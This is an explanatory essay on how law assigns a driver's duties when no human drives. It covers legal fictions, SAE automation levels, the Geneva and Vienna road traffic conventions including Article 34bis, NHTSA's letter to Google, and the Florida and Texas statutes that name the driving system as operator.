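# Who counts as the driver or operator when no human is driving, and what this suggests for AI agents

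## What the law asks of a driver, and what a legal fiction does

Legislators wrote most road traffic law on the assumption that a human drives every vehicle, and they attached duties, permissions and penalties to that person. Some vehicles now complete whole trips with nobody at the wheel, so lawmakers have had to decide who, if anyone, takes the driver's place. Their answers differ from country to country. These answers may also matter for AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as placing orders or running code), because companies are giving them other kinds of work, and much of the law on that work is also based on the assumption that a person does it.

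Suppose a driverless taxi enters a junction on a red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The only person in the taxi is a passenger in the back seat. A company runs the fleet, and one of its employees can watch through the taxi's cameras from a remote control room. Who broke the law? The passenger touched no controls, the employee gave no command, and nobody from the company was in the taxi. The software steered the taxi into the junction, but it doesn't have money or a licence to lose.

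The wording of older statutes does not help much. Bryant Walker Smith's blog post *Backseat Driving*, written when American states were first legislating on automated vehicles, gives the example of California's reckless driving offence, which only a "person who drives a vehicle upon a highway" can commit. If no person drives, it is unclear whether anyone can be guilty. Smith thought that without new legislation or regulation, there might be no definitive answer until an officer stopped an automated vehicle, somebody contested the ticket and a statewide court ruled on it.

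### The functions of a driver

"Driver" sounds like a plain description of someone turning a wheel. In law the word also ties at least seven functions to one person:

- Obeying the traffic rules. The driver must notice the red light and stop, and must do the same at every other signal and crossing on the way.
- Holding a licence. The state tests people before it lets them drive, and it can take the licence away from those who drive badly.
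- Being fit to drive. A licensed person may still be drunk or exhausted on a given evening, so the duty to be in a proper state applies afresh on every trip.
- Taking orders from the police. An officer can wave the driver through the red light, or tell the driver to pull over and produce documents.
- Helping after a crash. The driver must stop and give a name and address, and in many countries must also help the injured cyclist or call an ambulance.
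- Bearing the blame. Prosecutors charge the driver, and for serious offences they usually have to prove something about the driver's state of mind, such as the "willful or wanton disregard" in the Californian statute.
- Being the person through whom insurance pays. Where compensation depends on fault, the cyclist shows that the driver was careless, and the driver's insurer then pays.

These functions require different capacities. Stopping at a red light takes sensors and brakes, and software that has both can do it without any change in the law. Paying for a broken leg takes money, and punishment makes sense only for a person or organisation that might behave differently because of it. A human driver has all of these capacities to some degree, so legislators rarely had to separate the functions.

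Some road rules have never depended on who is driving. San Francisco issued the robotaxi company Waymo 8,309 parking citations, worth $957,008, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. A parking fine generally follows the vehicle to its registered owner, so the city didn't need to identify a driver. Running a red light is a harder case wherever only a driver can commit the offence.

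### What a legal fiction is

A legal fiction is a statement that lawyers treat as true for a set purpose, although everyone knows that it is false or unsettled. Lawyers have long used fictions to apply a rule to a case that the rule's words do not fit. The best-known modern account is "Legal Fictions", three essays that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller published in 1930 and 1931. *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* (Simon Stern, 2017) quotes Fuller's definition of a fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". A fiction is therefore neither a lie, which is meant to be believed, nor a mistake, which the speaker believes.

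Stern's examples include the plea that "Bordeaux is in London". An English court accepted this as true so that it could hear a dispute that the parties would otherwise have had to take to France. In 1773 Lord Mansfield likewise treated Minorca as being in London, in a case that the law review site Jotwell calls perhaps the most infamous of these fictions. The judges kept the rule about where they could hear cases, but heard cases it would otherwise have excluded. The Victorian legal historian Henry Maine, whom Stern also quotes, held that every legal fiction hides a change in a rule in this way, "its letter remaining unchanged, its operation being modified".

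Admiralty law, which covers ships and sea trade, has a fiction closer to the driverless taxi, because it lets a claimant sue the ship itself as a defendant. In the US Supreme Court's *Continental Grain Co. v. Barge FBL-585* (1960), a barge partly loaded with soybeans had sunk at a wharf in Memphis, and the grain company sued both the barge and its owner in New Orleans. A lower court ordered the case transferred to Memphis. The grain company objected that the barge was a defendant in its own right and that nobody could have sued it in Memphis when the suit was filed. The Supreme Court upheld the transfer. The fiction had helped claimants find a convenient court, and the Court would not use it to keep a case in an inconvenient one.

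English judges have since treated an action against a ship as also an action against its owner, once it goes past the initial stages. Lords Lloyd-Jones and Hamblen (2024) quote Lord Wilberforce's view to that effect in *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa*. The claimant still has considerable practical advantages in serving papers, arresting the ship and enforcing a judgment. A court can sell the ship to pay the claim, so an owner who wants it back has a strong reason to appear in court.

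The more familiar example is the company, which lawyers treat as a person. It can act only through human beings, so courts need rules to decide whose acts count as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers had used their employer, Meridian, in an attempt to take over a New Zealand company. Meridian had a duty to disclose a large shareholding once it knew of it, but its board knew nothing. The court held that the responsible manager's knowledge counted as Meridian's. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there was "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. A law that makes a company the driver of the taxi raises the same problem, because someone still has to say whose decision, or whose failure to act, counts as the company running the red light.

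### Fictions, definitions, presumptions and liability

A traffic statute can deal with the red light in several ways that resemble a fiction without being one. Legislators might define "driver" to include anyone who switches on an automated vehicle. A definition fixes what a word covers and makes no claim about who turned the wheel. They might instead create a presumption that the registered owner was driving, which the owner could rebut by proving, for instance, that a thief had the car that night. Evidence can defeat a presumption but not a fiction. As Maine explained, a foreigner in a Roman court could plead that he was a citizen, and the defendant was not allowed to deny it. Finally, legislators might require the fleet company to compensate anyone its taxis injure. This is an ordinary allocation of liability, like making an employer pay for harm caused by a careless delivery driver, and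 it does not require pretending that the employer was at the wheel.

The line between a definition and a fiction is the least clear of these, and Fuller worried about it. His example was the old rule that husband and wife are one person. He asked whether a couple would in fact be one person in law if a court really treated them that way. He answered that courts never did so consistently, so the rule misdescribed even the couple's legal position. The same test works for a statute that calls software the driver. If every consequence of being a driver fell on the software, the word would simply have a wider meaning. As long as nobody can fine or imprison the software, the label remains partly a fiction.

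Statutes and treaties usually create fictions through a deeming clause, a provision under which something "is deemed" to be the case. Nevada's motor vehicle department drafted an early example for cars. According to Smith, its first draft gave the "autonomous technology" all the rights and duties of a driver, "except those provisions which by their nature can have no application". A later draft instead deemed the operator to be the driver for the purpose of enforcing traffic laws. The operator was the person who caused the vehicle to engage its autonomous mode, whether or not that person was in the car. Smith doubted whether the department could lawfully deem the operator to be the driver, since Nevada's statute described a vehicle that drives itself.

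A clause that deems a company to be the driver may leave unclear how far the fiction applies, such as whether the company must also pass an eyesight test. British courts have faced similar questions in tax law. In *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, a UK Supreme Court case, Lord Briggs (2020) considered a diver who lived in South Africa and worked on the seabed in British waters. The court had to assume that he was an employee, but a British statute treats employed seabed divers as if they were running a business. Its purpose was only to let these divers, who commonly paid their own costs, deduct more expenses, as self-employed people can. A tax treaty let Britain tax foreign employees who worked there, but a self-employed South African with no permanent base in Britain was taxable only at home. If the fiction also applied to the treaty, Britain could not tax the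 diver's income from this work.

The Court of Appeal had let it carry over, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Drawing on earlier cases, Lord Briggs said that a court should find out for what purposes, and between which persons, Parliament created the fiction, and apply it that far. The court should avoid unjust or absurd results unless clear language compels them, but it should accept whatever would inevitably follow if the fiction were real. Lord Asquith had made this last point in 1951, when he said that people required by statute to imagine a state of affairs may not "cause or permit [their] imagination to boggle" at its corollaries. Lord Briggs conceded that these principles may conflict. A legislature that deems somebody to be a driver would therefore do well to list the duties it intends that person to have.

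The main argument for using a legal fiction is that it saves redrafting. A traffic code may mention the driver in hundreds of places, and one deeming clause supplies a driver for all of them. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver, and changing a treaty requirement like this also takes the agreement of other states. According to the encyclopedia entry *Constitutional Fictions*, Fuller thought of fictions as scaffolding that lawyers should take down when it is no longer needed.

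The danger is that a legal fiction can satisfy the words of a rule while nobody performs the function behind it. Under Nevada's later draft, a person who started the taxi from her kitchen would have been its driver. She could have received the ticket, and the state would have had some hold over her because the draft required a special endorsement on her driving licence. But she could not have braked for the light or given the cyclist first aid. Under the earlier draft, the software could have braked, but giving first aid is presumably among the duties that "by their nature" cannot apply to software, and the draft's exception would have left that duty with no one.

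### The vocabulary of driving automation

Lawmakers need to know what the vehicle does by itself to see which functions a human no longer performs. Most borrow their terms from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The dynamic driving task is all the real-time steering, braking, watching and manoeuvring that driving requires. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, which SAE International (2016) calls strategic. SAE International (2021) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Engineers design each system for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which are called its operational design domain.

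When something breaks or the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain, some systems issue a transition demand, which is a request for a person to take over the driving within a set time (SAE's term is "request to intervene"). Others bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by themselves, which is a stable, stopped state, for example on the hard shoulder.

SAE sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 covers cars with no automation, and Level 1 covers cars that help with either steering or speed. The legal difficulties begin with Level 2.

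| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who responds when the system fails or leaves its domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human driver, who supervises constantly while the car helps with both steering and speed | The human driver |
| 3 | The automated driving system, under defined conditions | A person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | The automated driving system, under defined conditions | The automated driving system |
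| 5 | The automated driving system, in all conditions in which humans can drive | The automated driving system |

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, as *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) explains for general readers. The taxi at the red light is also at Level 4. Level 5 remains hard to achieve.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so the same car can have a human driver on one street and none on the next. The levels describe the role that the design expects of each party, even if that party doesn't perform it. Someone who stops watching the road while cruise control adjusts the car's speed is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. In law, too, a driver who does the job badly is still the driver. But SAE wrote the document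 as a set of definitions, and a vehicle's level does not settle who is legally responsible for the vehicle.

SAE also avoided the word "control" when it defined the levels because, as Smith (2016) explains in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the word can mean different things. An engineer who hears that something controls an automated vehicle may picture a loop of sensors and actuators, while a lawyer may picture one party granting authority to another. Being able to control a vehicle also differs from exercising control. The employee in the taxi company's control room, for example, might have had a stop button and never pressed it.

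### Where the functions can go

When no human drives, the law can assign the driver's functions to the automated driving system, a company, a person in the vehicle, or a person elsewhere. Lawmakers have tried all four, often in combination.

The system does the driving at Levels 3 to 5, so it is the natural candidate for obeying traffic rules. Unlike the system, a company has assets to pay with, can apply for permits and lose them, and has reason to avoid fines. That company may be the developer, the fleet owner or the service operator, which may be different firms.

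Whether a person in the vehicle can help depends heavily on its level of automation. At Level 3, that person must be ready to take over, perhaps with only a few seconds' notice, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*. At Level 4, the passenger in the back of a taxi may be drunk, asleep or a child.

A person working remotely may do one of two jobs. In remote assistance, the person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. Either could talk to a police officer through the taxi's loudspeaker or call an ambulance for the cyclist, but only the remote driver could have braked for the red light.

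## How the Geneva and Vienna conventions came to accept driverless vehicles

Most governments could not choose freely among these candidates, because they had promised other governments that every vehicle on their roads would have a driver. They made this promise in the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which both give member states a common basis for their traffic laws and a framework for admitting each other's vehicles and drivers. If the taxi that ran the red light had no driver, the country may have breached a treaty just by allowing it onto the road.

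### What the two treaties require

Article 8 of the Geneva Convention states that every vehicle, or set of coupled vehicles, "shall have a driver". It adds that drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 8 of the Vienna Convention is almost identical, but it requires a driver only for a "moving" vehicle. Both treaties therefore require a person to be the driver and to be able to control the vehicle.

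The Geneva and Vienna conventions both define a driver almost circularly, leaving open what counts as driving. In the text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, the Vienna Convention defines a driver as "any person who drives a motor vehicle or other vehicle", or who guides animals on a road. The Geneva definition is similar and also covers a person "in actual physical control". Neither treaty explicitly states whether a company could be a driver. But the Vienna Convention refers to a "natural or legal person" when it discusses who owns a vehicle, and only to a "person" when it defines a driver, which suggests that the drafters had a human in mind.

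According to Smith's *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, the Geneva Convention had 99 parties in 2020 and the Vienna Convention had 81. Together they bound 133 states, 47 of which belonged to both. The Vienna Convention now has 91 parties, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Convention on Road Traffic*. They include France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Russia, but not China, Japan or the United States, which belongs only to the Geneva Convention. Spain and South Korea signed the Vienna Convention in the 1960s but have not ratified it. The United Kingdom has belonged to both conventions since it ratified the Vienna Convention in 2018.

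The treaties differ most in how their members can change them. Two-thirds of the parties to the Geneva Convention must expressly accept an amendment, which meant 66 governments on 2020 figures. Governments have proposed amendments, but none has passed, and many of the officials involved now regard the text as impossible to amend in practice. Concern about this procedure led the UN to call the conference that produced the Vienna Convention.

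The Vienna Convention treats a party's silence on a proposed amendment as consent. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* describes the procedure. The UN Secretary-General circulates a proposal, and the parties have twelve months to respond. If fewer than one-third of them reject it or call for a conference, it is "deemed to be accepted", a rule that existed long before anyone proposed a deeming clause for driverless cars. Six months later, the amendment enters into force for every party except those that objected.

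### Three readings of the driver requirement

Governments discuss both treaties in the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, often called WP.1, which is a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Automated vehicles have been on its agenda since the beginning of this century. Smith identifies three main ways the participants read Article 8.

On the first reading, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle counts as its driver. The taxi had no such person, so it broke Article 8, and the treaty would have to change before a country could lawfully allow it. This is probably how most people would read the words, but it causes the most trouble for a government that wants driverless vehicles.

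The second reading also accepts a human who directs the trip, for example by choosing the destination or telling the vehicle to stop. The driver might then be the passenger in the back seat or an employee in the control room. If a taxi is travelling empty to its next customer, the employee is the obvious candidate. All forms of automated driving can have a driver in this sense. The treaties' references to animals give this reading some support, since a person guiding a herd counts as a driver although the animals move themselves. The word "control" is harder to reconcile with this reading, because choosing where to go is a strategic decision that engineers exclude from the dynamic driving task, and a passenger who has entered an address has little control over how the vehicle responds to a red light.

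In an earlier article, *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014), Smith argued that a vehicle probably satisfies the Geneva Convention's driver requirement if a human can intervene in its operation. An employee with a stop button would seem to meet that test, even if she never presses it.

On the third reading, the requirement does not apply to automated driving, because the conventions' drafters did not contemplate it. Nobody at Geneva in 1949 was negotiating about software, but both treaties require a driver for "every" vehicle, and a court that took that word literally would have to be persuaded that the drafters left a gap.

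The first reading was more likely to appeal to civil law countries that had ratified the Vienna Convention and copied its provisions into national traffic law. Countries that favoured the second or third were more likely to have common law systems, to belong to the Geneva Convention and not to have copied it into their own codes. Smith says there are exceptions. One likely reason is that a government whose own traffic code repeats Article 8 has to worry about how its police and courts will apply those words, as well as about complaints from abroad.

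Procedure mattered too. Smith observes that when a solution looked achievable, participants became more interested in interpretations that would make it legally appropriate. A state that belongs only to the Geneva Convention cannot realistically get an amendment, so it has good reason to prefer a reading that doesn't require one. That reading may still be right, but the incentive is a reason for some caution about how neutral the legal arguments were.

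Some participants also feared that an unresolved treaty problem would delay the vehicles, while others feared that the vehicles would arrive anyway and states would be openly ignoring a treaty. Many parties had already taken steps at home to allow automated driving. Those that held the first reading said that an amendment was coming soon or that the conventions exempted certain limited activities. The rest regarded their national measures as evidence for their own interpretation. That can be a respectable argument in international law, because what states do under a treaty can help to show what it means.

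### Driver assistance and the 2018 resolution

The Vienna Convention's members first dealt with driver assistance, which was an easier problem than driverless vehicles. By the early 2010s, carmakers were selling systems that helped with steering and speed, and it was uncertain whether someone using them was still "able to control" the vehicle. The Secretary-General circulated an amendment in September 2014, and it took effect in 2016 as Article 8(5bis).

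The amendment covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven". It deems such a system to conform with the control requirement if the system meets the international rules for building, fitting and using vehicle equipment, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A car with lane-keeping assistance could therefore comply even if the human was not making every steering movement. But the human was still the driver, and the amendment did not provide for vehicles without one.

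By then, the Global Forum was used to working around its own texts. A 2006 amendment had discouraged drivers from doing anything other than driving, but how strictly it did so varied between its language versions. In English a driver "shall" minimise other activities, in French he "must avoid" them, and in Russian he "should avoid" them. The Forum later identified circumstances in which drivers may do other things.

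In September 2018 the Forum adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. Digital Watch's *Resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles* (2018) describes it as a guide for the parties to both conventions as they brought the technology into their national law. Among other things, the resolution recommends that automated driving systems comply with traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in a way that minimises danger. States are not legally bound to follow these recommendations.

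The Forum adopted the resolution by consensus, but its members disagreed about what it meant for the conventions. Some thought it supported the flexible readings, because the Forum could hardly have made recommendations for driverless vehicles unless the conventions already allowed such vehicles. Others saw it as a first step towards a formal amendment, and thought the recommendations could apply alongside Article 8 without changing its requirements.

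States that wanted an amendment also feared falling behind countries that did not think they needed one. Some hinted at acting alone if the Forum took too long. Smith's list of ways to do this includes sending a proposal to the Secretary-General without the Forum's endorsement, leaving the convention, and leaving it and then rejoining with a reservation against the driver rule. Other states suggested a new convention on automated driving. But if automated driving was contrary to the old treaties, a new one would release states from their existing obligations only if all the parties to the old treaty joined it.

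### How Article 34bis works

The compromise was a new article, Article 34bis, for the Vienna Convention alone. Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland sponsored the text in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), and the Forum adopted the amendment that September. The Secretary-General circulated it on 14 January 2021. The treaty record contains notices of acceptance from only four governments: Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The convention's procedure did not require more, and the article entered into force on 14 July 2022.

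Under its main sentence, the requirement for every moving vehicle to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system is in use, if the system meets two conditions. A final sentence limits the effect to one country's territory.

The article provides only that a state has met the requirement for a vehicle to have a driver. It leaves the definition of "driver" unchanged and does not deem anyone or anything to be one, whether the software, the passenger or the company. This is narrower than Nevada's draft rule, which deemed the person who started the vehicle to be its driver. It also avoids the kind of question that troubled the British courts in the seabed diver case. Because the article does not create an imaginary driver, nobody has to work out whether that driver is sober or holds a licence.

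The text does not mention Article 8's second requirement, that every driver must be able to control the vehicle. This is probably because the requirement applies to drivers, so it binds nobody when there is no driver.

The requirement to have a driver is deemed satisfied only while the vehicle is using an automated driving system. The amendment defines such a system as hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control is very close to SAE's dynamic driving task. For "sustained", the sponsors changed the French text from *ininterrompue* (uninterrupted) to *prolongée* (prolonged), perhaps so that a brief interruption would not take a system outside the definition.

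According to the sponsors' memorandum, Article 34bis does not apply to the driver assistance systems covered by Article 8(5bis), so somebody whose car helps with steering and speed is still a driver with a driver's duties. A vehicle can also move in and out of Article 34bis during a single trip. A person who takes over after a transition demand is a driver in the ordinary sense. If the system switched itself off on a motorway and nobody took over, the car would be moving without a driver, and the article would no longer cover it.

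The technical condition is that the system must comply with national technical regulations and with any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their parts. Authorities use these rules to approve vehicles, or manufacturers use them to certify vehicles. The rules may include UN regulations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026.

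The system must also comply with "domestic legislation governing operation". The sponsors explain that this lets a state add its own requirements for the use of automated vehicles. A country could, for example, require a permit, a human supervisor or a maximum speed.

Read strictly, the operating condition could leave an automated vehicle without a driver in law because it broke a traffic rule. If traffic law is part of the "legislation governing operation", the system in the example stopped complying when the taxi went through the red light, and the taxi lost the benefit of the deeming clause. It would then have no driver, in breach of Article 8, because of an error that a human could make and still count as the driver. A more sensible reading is that the condition concerns the general terms on which a country lets the system operate. However, the text does not limit the condition in this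 way, and the sponsors' memorandum refers only to "legal requirements related to both vehicle design and vehicle operation".

The effect is limited to the country whose rules the system meets. The reason, according to UNECE's memorandum, is that no party should have to accept automated driving systems, or take action to prevent them, merely because another party allows them. A driverless lorry that satisfies Swedish law must therefore also satisfy Norwegian law when it crosses into Norway. This limit was probably necessary to get agreement, but it is a loss for a treaty whose main purpose is to make international traffic easier.

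### Why the wording is ambiguous

The Forum needed a text that two groups with opposing readings of the conventions could accept. One group thought the Vienna Convention prohibited driverless vehicles and had to be amended. The other thought both conventions already allowed them, and did not want amending the Vienna Convention to imply that the unamended Geneva Convention was an obstacle.

The phrase "deemed to be satisfied" suits governments that held any of the three readings, because it leaves open whether the requirement would be met without the article. Under the first reading, the article is a legal fiction in the full sense, because there is no driver and the treaty proceeds as though the requirement were met. A government that held the second or third reading can take the article as confirming that the requirement was already met.

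The British government took the second position. The Department for Transport calls the amendment "merely clarificatory" and says it restates what the country was already doing. The department also says the United Kingdom took a leading role in proposing a draft that suited its requirements, so the government evidently saw some value in the amendment even though it did not think the country needed one.

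Smith defends this ambiguity because it preserved the Forum's practice of working by consensus and let members move from arguing about whether driverless vehicles were legal to discussing the conditions for using them safely. These benefits were considerable, given that some states had been considering leaving the convention. But the members agreed on wording without settling what "driver" means, so its meaning is still open wherever else the treaties use the word.

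### The duties that Article 34bis leaves open

The Vienna Convention often uses the word "driver", including in its definition of the duty to "give way". Under Article 1, a driver who must give way may not continue if doing so might force "the drivers of other vehicles" to change speed or direction abruptly. If two driverless taxis meet at a junction, then on a literal reading neither has a driver who owes this duty or a driver whom it protects. Any sensible court would conclude that the taxis must still avoid a collision, but Article 34bis would give it little help in reaching that conclusion, because the article deals only with the requirement to have a driver.

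Some gaps are harder to fill by common sense. The convention also requires drivers to hold a permit, to be in a fit physical and mental condition, and to stop and identify themselves after a crash. Software cannot usefully give an injured person its name and address, and Article 34bis does not specify who should do so instead.

This omission can reasonably be defended because treaties bind states, and states have always decided for themselves whom to fine or prosecute. Countries also differ on matters such as whether a company can commit a crime, so an article naming a responsible party might never have gained enough support. According to the Department for Transport, the amendment lets each country ensure, in a way that fits its own law, that somebody or something still fulfils the driver's usual duties.

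The treaty allows a country to do this but does not require it. A national law might do no more than permit approved vehicles to operate without a human driver. A system that complied with that law and the technical rules would seem to satisfy Article 34bis, even if nobody had to help the cyclist or answer for the red light. The treaty therefore carries the same risk as Nevada's drafts, that the wording of a rule is satisfied while nobody performs the function behind it. Whether this becomes a problem in practice depends almost entirely on national legislation.

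The existing conventions address governments and drivers and set requirements for vehicles, but they do not address the companies that develop automated driving systems. Smith suggests that a future treaty could cover these companies directly, and says that they will, in a sense, be driving the vehicles.

### States that belong to both conventions

The amendment changed the driver rule in the Vienna Convention but not the nearly identical rule in the Geneva Convention. A state that belongs to both might therefore have to argue that a driverless taxi satisfies the driver requirement under Vienna but not under Geneva. As of 2020, this was a possible problem for 47 states.

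Some participants in the Forum say that the Geneva Convention no longer binds a state that has ratified the later Vienna Convention. They point out that the UN intended the Vienna Convention as a replacement and that, under Article 48, it shall "terminate and replace" the earlier treaty. But Article 48 does this only "in relations between the Contracting Parties", so other participants conclude that a state keeps its Geneva obligations towards states that never joined the Vienna Convention. On this reading, the United Kingdom would deal with France under the Vienna Convention and with the United States under the Geneva Convention. This second view seems stronger, since two parties to a contract cannot normally cancel what one of them owes to a third.

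The British government avoids the difficulty by maintaining that both conventions were flexible enough from the start. It has a practical reason to do so, because when it accepted the amendment, the Vienna Convention did not cover the Crown Dependencies, such as the Isle of Man, or the overseas territories. These were still under the Geneva Convention and a 1926 treaty, and the Department for Transport says that both of those also leave enough room for automated vehicles.

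A state that believed the Vienna Convention needed amending has no such easy answer. If "shall have a driver" prohibited driverless vehicles under that convention until 2022, almost the same words in the Geneva Convention would seem to prohibit them still. The state could change its mind about the old text, or cite the growing number of countries that allow driverless vehicles as evidence of what the text now means. It could also do nothing and expect that nobody will complain. That expectation may well be right, since the states most attached to the Geneva Convention tend to read it flexibly.

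### The unfinished new instrument

UNECE also has a group of experts tasked with drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. The group could in principle fill the gaps Article 34bis leaves. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) set an ambitious first timetable, with a recommendation on the type of instrument due by December 2022 and an initial set of legal provisions by May 2023, but allowed for delays.

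The timetable did slip. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the ninth session* (2024), for a meeting that December, lists further discussion of the term "driver", the roles humans have while an automated system is driving, and traffic rules written as requirements for drivers. The experts had also been going through both conventions and the later resolutions line by line. So more than two years after Article 34bis entered into force, they were still working on the questions that its wording had let governments avoid. The agenda scheduled another session for April 2025.

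The work may since have moved to another group. UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026), written for the committee that oversees the Global Forum, announces a new informal working group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic, with co-chairs from Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The agenda does not mention the older expert group or list any of its reports for approval. It is unclear whether the older group has ended, paused or handed over its task. The Global Forum had a session scheduled for 5 to 9 October 2026, but no draft of the new instrument appears to be public as of late 2026. For now, countries that want a rule on who must perform a missing driver's duties have to write it into their own laws.

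## Laws that name the driving system as the operator

In the United States, federal officials and several state legislatures have identified the software as the driver of a driverless car. The best-known federal example is a letter to Google, dated 4 February 2016, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles.

### Google's question to the safety agency

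Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, planned a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google (2015) argued that a passenger who could control the brakes or lights might act against the system's decisions and make the car less safe.

Under the American system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a new model meets the federal safety standards. It doesn't need government approval before selling the car, though NHTSA may test it afterwards. Google therefore had to work out for itself what the standards required of its car. Many of them mention a driver, and the federal regulations define the driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system", but nobody in Google's car would sit there.

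Google suggested three readings. They would have different effects on, for example, the rule that certain warning lights must be visible to the driver:

- "Driver" might have no meaning for this car, so the rule would not apply.
- The driver might be the self-driving system, which would have to receive the warning electronically.
- The "driver's position" might be the left front seat, so the light would have to be visible from there, even though the person in that seat could not drive.

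NHTSA chose the second reading. In its *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016), chief counsel Paul Hemmersbaugh reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, it is more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is ...". He rejected the third reading because the person in the left front seat could not steer, though Google could still put warning lights there. The regulation still defined a driver as an occupant, so the agency was extending the word to cover a piece of equipment. Hemmersbaugh wrote that NHTSA would consider updating the definition.

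Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, called the interpretation "significant", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). But he said manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the safety standards.

### Why a car without a brake pedal still failed

NHTSA agreed to treat Google's driving system as the driver under the federal brake standard, but this did not change what equipment the car had to have. The standard requires that a car's main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA understood Google's claim that the system could brake electronically and stop the car as quickly as required. The car still failed the standard because it had no foot control and the system, as Hemmersbaugh pointed out, had "neither feet nor hands".

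A rule on headlamps caused the same problem, because it requires a switch that the driver can operate with a simple movement of the hand or foot. NHTSA could interpret such rules in a letter but not rewrite them. Google would have to either wait for the agency to formally amend the standards or apply for an exemption by showing that its design was equally safe.

Some other rules were also hard to apply to a driving system. The rules on rear visibility depend on where the driver's eyes are, and the standard for windscreen wipers is based on measurements from the driver's seat. The system had no seat, and no eyes in the sense the rule assumes. NHTSA said it would need to consider whether a car that no human can drive needs wipers.

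Treating the driving system as the driver fitted the wording of a further group of rules, but NHTSA could not test whether a car complied with them. The agency agreed, for instance, that controls which must be "operable by" the driver could be operable by the system, but it had no procedure for checking that they were. It concluded that a manufacturer could not certify a car to a standard unless the agency could verify the claim.

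NHTSA (2020) withdrew this last conclusion, but not the reading of "driver", in a notice published that December. The agency returned to its older position that a manufacturer must take reasonable care when it certifies a car, but may rely on evidence such as simulations or engineering analysis. The notice's example is electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. NHTSA's test uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so the agency cannot run it on a car without one, but such a car might still stay within the standard's limits. The brake rule, by contrast, explicitly required a foot control, so a manufacturer that wanted to leave out the pedal still needed an exemption until NHTSA changed the rule.

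The letter concerned how to build a car, and NHTSA limited it to the facts Google had described. It did not settle who would get the ticket if the car ran a red light, because in the United States the states regulate drivers, licences and traffic.

### Florida's deeming clause

In Florida, an automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator" of a vehicle while the system is engaged, whether or not a person is inside (section 316.85, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, Florida Senate, 2024). A fully autonomous vehicle does not need a licensed human operator, and the state's other traffic laws may not be read as requiring one unless a law provides otherwise.

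Naming the driving system as the operator solves a problem that Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention left open. If two driverless taxis meet at a junction in Florida, each has an operator that can owe the other a duty to give way. The taxi that ran the red light and hit the cyclist also had an operator, which was the driving system and not the passenger in the back seat, so it is easier to say that someone or something broke the rule.

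But section 316.85 does not specify who receives the ticket. The deeming clause applies "unless the context otherwise requires", which would let a court stop treating the system as the operator where doing so makes no sense, such as when somebody has to pay a fine. The court would then have to look elsewhere to determine who must pay. Nevada's early draft had the same weakness.

### How Texas changed its mind

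Texas adopted a rule in 2017, which FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2024) reproduces. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced that rule.

| | 2017 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Operator while the system drives | The owner of the driving system | The driving system |
| Purpose | Solely to assess compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws | General, including to assess compliance with those laws |
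| Who receives a citation | The system's owner, as the operator | The vehicle's owner, or the authorisation holder if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation |
| Driving licence | The system is "considered to be licensed" | No licence or licensed human is necessary |

The 2017 law needed only one clause to assign responsibility for the driving to someone who could pay a fine. If the taxi ran a red light, the owner of its driving system counted as the operator and could be ticketed, even if that owner was a company with all its staff in another state. This created a rather strange pair of legal fictions, in which the owner was the operator but the software held the licence.

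The 2025 law describes the driving more accurately because it names the software, rather than the owner, as the operator. But software cannot pay a ticket or appear in court, so legislators added a second clause, under which the vehicle's owner or the authorisation holder "shall be issued any citation" for a traffic violation. This clause is an ordinary allocation of liability, like a parking fine, rather than a second fiction.

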